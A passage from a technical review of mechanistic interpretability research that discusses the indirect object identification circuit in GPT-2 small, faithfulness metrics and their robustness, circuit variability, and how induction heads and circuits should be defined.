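Wang and colleagues developed their tests on the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). They found this circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces what one head sends to a chosen receiver without changing what it sends to other heads. They began with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that feed into those, and so on.

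The circuit implements a simple algorithm: list the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads do this as follows:

1. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads get the same information through the previous token heads, which have already marked "went" as the word after "John".
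2. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") read the record from the second "John". They write into the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. The name mover heads, also at "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

| Class | Heads | Some of the evidence for its role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Attend mainly to the token before |
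| Duplicate token | 2 | On random text, attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | 2 | On repeated random text, find the earlier copy and raise the logit of the token that followed it |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Patching them makes the name movers attend more to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Their weights copy the attended name in over 95% of trials, against under 20% for an average head |
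| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Write the name when the name movers are missing |

These counts, from the body of the paper, add up to 23, but Wang and colleagues give a total of 26 heads, and 28 in the conference abstract. The 26 heads, each at the positions where it matters, make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

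The heads in the first step mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

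With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, the circuit reached a logit difference of about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This test left the MLP blocks in place. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

The circuit did less well on completeness. It stayed close to the model when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads, from both. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's full logit difference. The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads barely met it. Each head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference in some setting.

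They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It has about half as many heads, but its score was closer to the model's, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Removing random sets of heads then showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. It resembles P1 in the table above, but in a real network.

The algorithm also led to a successful prediction. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, then mentioning Mary twice should cause the model to make more mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small rank "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

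GPT-2 small's solution to indirect object identification is much larger than the task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two heads that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly.

### Do backup heads belong to the circuit?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers to check whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the output. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the subject.

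*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar effect during factual recall, where removing one attention layer made another contribute more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such "self-repair" in several model families on ordinary training text. The repair was partial, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overcorrected.

If backup heads do nothing until someone damages the network, one could reasonably leave them out of an account of how it normally works. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along. They vary the signal in an upstream component by degrees instead of deleting it. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 lies halfway. They then measure how much a later part $r$ contributes to the right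 answer and fit a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1. The part contributes −0.5 at the normal dose, which counts against the answer, and +0.5 at dose 0. A researcher who compared only these two points would conclude that the part had acted as an emergency backup, although it responded to the signal in the same way at every dose. The contribution of a true emergency backup would stay flat until the signal dropped below some level and then rise.

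In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. The case for including at least these seven heads therefore doesn't depend on what happens after damage.

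### Testing published circuits statistically

A score of 87% means little without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often on random prompts.
- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
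- **Minimality.** Removing an edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit for comparison.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and these behaved as the definitions require. The other four came from trained models:

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
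|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Toy transformer | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Toy transformer | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year ("greater-than") | GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A pass is only limited evidence, because it means that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss one. They did confirm the minimality failures by removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

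The circuits did much better on easier tests, which compare each circuit with random subgraphs. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

Removing a circuit and measuring the damage takes little compute, but it proved to be an unreliable test of completeness. When the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This pattern disappeared when the replacements were zeros.

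### The score depends on how researchers measure it

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched. They then rescored the IOI circuit, changing one choice at a time:

- **Nodes or edges.** Wang and colleagues had specified a circuit of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves all connections between the surviving heads intact. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores.
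- **Replacement value.** Activations from other prompts gave lower scores than averages did, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position, instead of only where the circuit says a head is inactive, gave lower scores.

Cutting edges at specific positions fits the original hypothesis best. With that method, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

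A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI data, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They worried that the circuit matches the model only on average.

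In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show that most of these extreme scores are harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio that divides by the size of the model's own response, so it becomes extreme when that response is close to zero. On such prompts, the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than on other prompts.

The choice of replacement value can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, since positions are the same in every input, so the edge is unnecessary under that test. But replacing the value with zeros removes the position information, which makes the edge essential. ACDC had seemed to do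 poorly on compiled models when it used corrupted inputs because the researchers had compared its output with the circuit that is correct for zeros. When compared with the circuit that is correct for corrupted inputs, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly.

The choice of ablation also matters for IOI. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that behavior in place and isolates the choice between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be optimal for a set of prompts only with respect to a specified ablation and metric.

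### Removing the threshold from the score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fix the prompts and the corrupted inputs so that different methods face the same task. They define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model.

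They also point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the parts that help with the task, and the other is to find all parts that affect it. The negative name movers belong in the circuit only for the second purpose. The benchmark therefore has two scores, each of which covers circuits of every size:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

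Here $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when allowed to keep a fraction $k$ of the edges. Mueller and colleagues estimate both integrals from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. A circuit with $f$ = 1.2 raises CPR, where higher is better, but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD, where 0 is best.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, random subgraphs had a CMD of 0.75, while EAP and EAP-IG both reached 0.03. EAP-IG also did well on IOI in three newer models, with scores from 0.01 to 0.04. Methods that select whole nodes did worse, at 0.27 or more in GPT-2 small, because selecting a node includes all its outgoing edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the benchmark, combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both brought further gains.

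A method can have a good CMD without finding the right edges. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve IOI with a circuit they had chosen, and checked how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. EAP-IG scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78, despite a CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2 small. The CMD and the ranking scores come from different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

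### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they approximated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

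Méloux and colleagues then resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search with EAP-IG. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Changing the search settings had larger effects. In one case the overlap with a reference circuit fell to 0.086, though one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8.

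Better estimates can reduce some of this variation. EAP-IG gives the gradient equal weight at each of its $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Wu and colleagues instead weight the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves during that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\, \frac{a_K - a_0}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\, (a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

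where $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient there. Suppose that an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 2 during the second, with gradients of 5 and 1. EAP-IG gives it a score of 6, although the gradient of 5 applied only while the activation was standing still. CEAP gives it 2. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much under resampling as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

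But when prompts are rephrased, the network itself seems to do different things. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits for IOI and greater-than also depended on the template. Méloux and colleagues had found more stability under paraphrasing, with an average index of 0.80, but they averaged over many prompts before selecting edges and did not paraphrase the agreement task. A circuit averaged over templates can look stable even if no single template uses it.

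Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven methodological choices at once for IOI in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Much of this low overlap is due to size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one can share at most 0.1% of their edges. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in whether they placed the behaviour mainly in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes.

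### Something in the network, or the output of a method?

These results have led some researchers to doubt that "circuit" names a thing inside the network. Méloux and colleagues write a circuit as

$$C = \mathcal{A}(\hat{S}, \Lambda)$$

where $\hat{S}$ stands for the estimated importance of every edge, $\Lambda$ for settings such as the threshold, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the rule that selects edges. Only part of this comes from the network. If two research groups change $\Lambda$, they can report different circuits for the same model without either making a mistake. The design of MIB also fits this view, since it ranks methods over all thresholds and gives no verdict on any one circuit. Makou and colleagues mention a further difficulty, that a network may have several circuits with no error at all.

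Several results support the opposing view that a circuit is a property of the model and not only of the method used to find it. In compiled transformers, whose circuits are known, search methods recover them exactly once the ablation matches the question. On this view, Miller and colleagues showed that researchers who use different ablations are asking different questions, each of which can have a definite answer. Published circuits also outperform random subgraphs by a wide margin, and some of the instability comes from estimation error that better methods can reduce. Ahmad and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, based on the model's weights, which do not depend on any choice of prompt or ablation. They measured by intervention how strongly an upstream component was coupled to a later one, and found that this strength correlated with how well the two components' weights align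 (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in four models).

The effect of cutting a given edge, on given prompts and with a given replacement, is a fact about the network that anyone can measure again. The circuit's boundary is a fact about the network only if a clear gap separates the edges that matter from the rest. Compiled models have such a gap, but GPT-2 small apparently does not, since the weakest heads in the IOI circuit change the result by about 1% and removing a fifth of its edges has little effect. A published list of edges is therefore hard to interpret without the prompts, ablation, metric and threshold that produced it.

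Wu and colleagues suggest that researchers could define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, rather than choosing a task first and then looking for its circuit. The boundaries between tasks would then depend on the network. But nobody yet has a principled way to tell which prompt templates share a circuit, and researchers would still need a threshold for deciding when two circuits are the same.

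## Must a definition specify the wiring, or do the properties of the parts suffice?

A network with only two hidden units shows what a description of the parts can leave out. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the hidden units are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

where ReLU turns negative totals into zero. The unit $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on, and $h_2$ responds only when both are. The output is $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$. The table shows it for three choices of the weights $(w_1, w_2)$.

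| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output, weights (1, −2) | Output, weights (1, −1) | Output, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | | | | XOR: exactly one input is on | OR: at least one is on | AND: both are on |

The hidden units behave identically in all three networks. A researcher could record their responses to every possible input and still not know which function the network computes, because the difference lies entirely in the two output weights.

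Even if a unit's effect on the output counts as one of its properties, a description that includes this effect already includes some of the wiring. Ablating $h_2$, for example, measures its connection to the output. With both inputs on, setting $h_2$ to zero changes the output from 0 to 2 in the XOR network, from 1 to 2 in the OR network and from 1 to 0 in the AND network. In a deep network, a part can affect the output through many later parts, and its total effect doesn't show which ones. The practical question is therefore how much of the wiring a definition should include.

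### Two definitions of an induction head

Researchers have defined induction heads both by their behaviour and by their wiring. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Suppose the sequence contains "lamp river" and "lamp" then appears again. An induction head attends from the second "lamp" to "river", which Olsson and colleagues call prefix matching, and raises the logit of "river", which they call copying. Random tokens make this a strict test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

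The researchers score both properties. For prefix matching, they generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times, and average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. For copying, they convert the head's output into logits, keep only those above the average, and calculate what share of the increase goes to the token the head attended to. They rescale this share to run from −1 to 1.

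The wiring definition requires the two-head mechanism described by Elhage and colleagues, in which a previous-token head feeds the induction head's keys (K-composition). In the sequence "lamp river ... lamp", the key at "river" contains "lamp", so it matches the query from the second "lamp".

Olsson and colleagues also measure this connection directly in the weights. For a possible induction head $h_2$, they compute

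$$W = \sum_{h_1} p_{h_1}\, W_E^{T}\, W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\, W_E$$

where the sum covers all heads $h_1$ in earlier layers and $p_{h_1}$ is the average attention that $h_1$ pays to the previous token. Each row of $W$ stands for the current token and each column for the token just before the position that $h_2$ might attend to. The diagonal entries cover the cases in which these two tokens are the same. Their sum, the trace, should be large and positive for an induction head.

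An invented example with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog", shows why the strength of the connection isn't enough. The size in the table is the Frobenius norm, $\lVert W \rVert_F$, on which Elhage and colleagues base their measure of composition.

| Row for "cat" | Row for "dog" | Size | Trace | Where the later head attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 0, 4 | 6.5 | 9 | To whatever followed the same token |
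| 1, 5 | 4, 0 | 6.5 | 1 | To whatever followed the other token |
| −5, −1 | 0, −4 | 6.5 | −9 | Away from whatever followed the same token |

K-composition is equally strong in all three cases, but only the head with a trace of 9 does induction.

In their small models without MLP blocks, Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score correlated well with the trace, and the copying score correlated well with a measure based on the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix. They chose the behavioural definition for their wider study because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP blocks.

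### Heads that meet one definition but not the other

Alexandre Variengien, who also worked on the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), warns in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that people often confuse the two definitions. They find heads with high scores in a large model and assume that the mechanism from the two-layer model explains them.

It may not, because a transformer can produce the same behaviour in other ways. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one alternative in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. Suppose the first "lamp" is at position 12, "river" at position 13, and the second "lamp" at position 40:

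1. At position 40, an earlier head attends to the first "lamp" and copies its position, 12.
2. The later head's query shifts this number forward by one, to 13.
3. The later head attends to position 13 and copies "river".

This head could score perfectly on both tests, but the information enters through its query (Q-composition), without a previous-token head. Removing the previous-token heads should therefore leave this head working but disable one that relies only on K-composition. GPT-2 may well use both routes, since *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found strong K-composition from a previous-token head into all five of GPT-2 small's induction heads.

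Olsson and colleagues also built "smeared key" models, which mix each token's key with the key of the token before it. This lets a single layer do induction without any earlier head. According to Variengien, the earlier head in other models may look back more than one token, so that the induction head matches a longer phrase.

Heads with similar scores can also have different jobs. Two name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, and two heads that Wang and colleagues classified as induction heads, are in the top 10% on both scores. During IOI, the name movers write the answer to the output, while the induction heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads. The copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it misses the induction heads' most important connection in this task.

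Other studies have found further differences among heads labeled induction heads. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, examined Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts where the current token had appeared several times with different successors. Some induction heads preferred the latest successor, others preferred the earliest, and some also took into account what came before the current token. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a summary of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Across 12 models, the scores for the two types were correlated. But ablating the function vector heads reduced the models' ability to learn a task from examples more than ablating the induction heads did, so a high induction score can partly reflect a different mechanism.

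Induction scores that count only exact repeats of a token can also miss heads that work much like induction heads. For example, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that handles rhymes. From "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound, and copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

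The wiring definition also leaves things out. Variengien notes that even in the two-layer model, induction heads use many more paths than the one in the standard account, and that nobody knows what the extra paths do. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* reports quick experiments on a two-layer transformer that also suggest the ideal mechanism is incomplete. A single edge from a previous-token head to an induction head is a simplification, but it predicts which ablations should matter.

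### The same heads in two tasks

If a head has a stable function, that function should be recognisable in more than one task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in GPT-2 medium. They first used path patching to find a circuit for IOI, and all the types of head known from GPT-2 small were active in the larger model too. They then used the same method to find a circuit for the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt gives one solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

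Of the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32, or 78%, were the same. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (a name in IOI, an object in Colored Objects), and mover heads copy the answer. Most of these heads are shared. The main difference is in the heads between them, which give the repetition opposite effects on the movers. In IOI, inhibition heads use the repetition to turn the movers' attention away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads use it to turn the movers' attention towards the right colour.

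Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content gatherer heads by blocking these heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. When they blocked three other heads from the same layers instead, accuracy was 49.9%.

The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they didn't help. One of them spread its attention over all three colours, including the correct one. Patching these heads with activations from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token and had little effect.

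Merullo and colleagues then tried to repair the circuit by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The repair caused no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so 93.7% measures what the heads could do with the right input, which the model doesn't provide by itself. The gain from the negative mover is also almost automatic, because that head lowers the logit of anything it attends to.

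The effect of the inhibition heads on the rest of the model is better evidence. After the repair, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit. This supports the view that heads have stable functions, since both types of head did in Colored Objects what they do in IOI. But Merullo and colleagues identify the reusable unit as the inhibition heads together with the movers they influence. Both tasks use the same weights, so the connection between these heads existed before the repair, but in Colored Objects the model had no useful signal to send through it.

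The 78% overlap is weaker evidence than the repair. Li and Subramani treated a circuit as a set of nodes and tested how specific such sets are to their tasks across six tasks and five models. If a list of components captures how a model does addition, ablating it should harm addition more than ablating the list for another task. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points when components were ranked by EAP-IG and 5.4 points with another ranking method. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied a lot between prompts. Under EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for a single prompt, compared with 88.6% for components.

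Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing a computation. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so this explanation does not apply directly to their 78% figure. Li and Subramani still cite that result when they argue that shared components need not mean a shared algorithm. They didn't compare edges, so their experiments don't show whether comparing the wiring would separate the tasks better.

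### Choosing heads by what they attend to

A simple way to look for a known circuit in a new model is to search for heads with the right attention patterns. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether the heads found this way matter to the task. The study covers three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 MLPs in every layer. The four tasks are IOI, completing a date with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

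For IOI, Xu looked for name movers by comparing how much each head attends from the end of the sentence to the right name and to the wrong one. Xu used the opposite comparison to find S-inhibition heads. Xu then replaced the outputs of the selected heads with their averages and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, repeating the draw ten times. The table gives the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points. Brackets show the mean and standard deviation of the random draws where Xu reports them.

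| Heads selected by attention to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| The token after an earlier copy (induction) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| The right name (name movers) | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| The wrong name (S-inhibition) | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

All three models prefer the right name to the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but the heads that matter most have a different attention pattern in each. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that look like name movers slightly raises accuracy. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowers it by 33 points, but ablating both groups together lowers it by 53. Testing each group separately would not reveal this interaction.

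The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on the metric. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads didn't reduce accuracy, but it cut the logit difference, the model's margin in favor of the right answer, from 3.95 to 0.95.

The same method worked very well for one task in one model. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads that attend to the starting year lowered accuracy on the date task by 69 points, while ablating random heads had no effect. Ablating the corresponding heads in OLMo and OLMoE lowered accuracy by only 1 and 5 points. On the task about people and cities, ablating the selected heads in Pythia 1B *raised* accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of those five heads mainly attend to the first token of the text. When Xu excluded heads of this type and searched again, ablating the new selection lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected of a real circuit. In OLMo, the same exclusion removed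 the heads that mattered, and ablating the new selection had almost no effect.

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve task-model combinations share the same main type of head at the same effect size. This is a weak criterion, because effect sizes will nearly always differ, and previous-token heads have the largest effect in five of the twelve. The individual results are more convincing, and show that an attention pattern alone is a poor guide to whether a head matters for a task.

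Xu's results don't show that a definition based on wiring would do better, because Xu ablated whole heads, not individual edges. The attention pattern is also only half of what a head does. Wang and colleagues had checked that the name movers' weights copy the name they attend to. Xu's selection method omits this check, so a fuller description of each head might have predicted more.

Luger and colleagues give two reasons why attention patterns can mislead. First, a head may have several unrelated functions. A head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to measure the length of a line also links the two tokens that make up a year and the pieces of long words. Second, a head's attention may be caused by an earlier head. Another head in the same model tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated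 word, "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

The explanation was K-composition. An earlier head attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote information about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head used this information as its key. The word "a" alone would not have revealed this link, so the researchers could explain the later head's behaviour only by finding the earlier one.

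### Arguments for defining circuits by their parts

Functional definitions, which describe what parts do, take little computation to apply. Olsson and colleagues calculated their head scores for 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters, at many points during training, using only ten short sequences for each score. Searching for edges with ACDC takes far more computation. Scores are therefore useful for finding candidate heads, but they don't show that heads with the same score work in the same way. In GPT-2, the scores cannot distinguish K-composition from the mechanism that uses positions.

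Functional definitions also carry over easily to other models. Prefix matching means the same thing in every transformer, so researchers have been able to look for induction heads in models of very different sizes. A list of edges between numbered heads can't be applied to a model with a different number of layers, but a wiring description can also refer to functions. "A previous-token head feeds the keys of a head that copies" applies to any transformer with at least two layers of attention, and a researcher can test it by cutting that connection. This kind of description still needs functional scores to identify the heads, so the two approaches work best together.

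A harder objection to wiring definitions is that nearly every component in a transformer is connected to every later one. Few of the virtual weights between components are exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose which connections are strong enough to count. Repeated searches of the same network can also return rather different lists of edges. The need to choose a cut-off applies to functional definitions too, because attention to the right token can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no natural threshold separates induction heads from other heads. Still, a wiring definition should state how strong a connection must be, and compared with what.

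Finally, exact weights specify too much. In the small network at the start of this section, one can double the weights going into $h_1$ and halve its output weight:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad w_1 = 0.5$$

Different weights can produce the same output for every input, so a definition that listed the exact weights would wrongly treat one circuit as several. This also happens in transformers, where attention scores depend on the product $W_{QK}$, which many different pairs of query and key matrices can produce.

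Even the products don't have to be exact. Suppose the output of the small network counts as "on" whenever it is above 0.5, and the output weights are $(1, -w)$. The output is 1 with one input on and $2 - w$ with both on, so the network computes XOR if $w$ is greater than 1.5 and OR if $w$ is smaller. A definition can state this range without fixing the weight, so the argument rules out only the strictest kind of wiring requirement.

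### How much wiring to specify

The requirement can take several strengths, and each excludes something that a weaker one allows.

| What the definition specifies | Effect in the small network | Application to an induction head | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which nodes connect | Separates AND, where $h_1$ has no link to the output, from XOR and OR | A previous-token head feeds a later head | A later head that merely passes on the previous token |
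| Which input the connection enters | Makes no difference, as the output has only one input | The signal enters the keys, not the values or queries | A head that avoids the matching position |
| The sign | Cannot separate XOR from OR | A match increases attention | A match too weak to change where the head attends |
| The weights, within a range | Separates XOR from OR | A match outweighs the other influences on attention | Differences that do not affect the function |

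How much a definition must specify depends on the claim it supports. Behavioural scores are enough to show that a model contains heads that can continue a repeated sequence. Predicting that ablating a previous-token head will disable an induction head requires knowing that the two are connected and that the signal enters the induction head's keys. The comparison of IOI with Colored Objects also required the sign of the signal's effect on attention, because the same repetition signal pushed attention away from a word in one task and towards it in the other. The sign of a head's contribution can also differ between models. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared, hurt IOI performance in GPT-2 but help it in Pythia.

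ACDC and the other common search methods list edges without their signs or strengths, so the lists for the XOR and OR networks would look identical. This is a problem when researchers compare lists from different networks, but not when they study a single network, because its weights supply the missing information.

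## Does a network have only one circuit for a task?

If the wiring defines a circuit, two different sets of edges are two circuits. This is a problem even within a single network, because it can contain several sets of edges that each do the whole task. For example, suppose we add a unit $h_3$ to the small network from the previous section. $h_3$ is a copy of $h_1$, so both count how many inputs are on, while $h_2$ still responds only when both are on. The output is $h_1 + h_3 - 4h_2$, and any value above 0.5 means "on".

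| Inputs on | $h_1$ | $h_3$ | $h_2$ | Full output | Output without $h_3$ | Output without $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The full network computes XOR, and it still does with one of the two copies removed. The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ is therefore a faithful circuit with no unnecessary units, but so is the pair $h_3$ and $h_2$, and there is no reason to prefer either. The two circuits aren't independent, because both need $h_2$. Removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves only $h_3$, which computes OR. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would resolve the ambiguity by requiring all three units, but researchers can rarely run that test in full on a language model.

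### Listing every circuit in a small network

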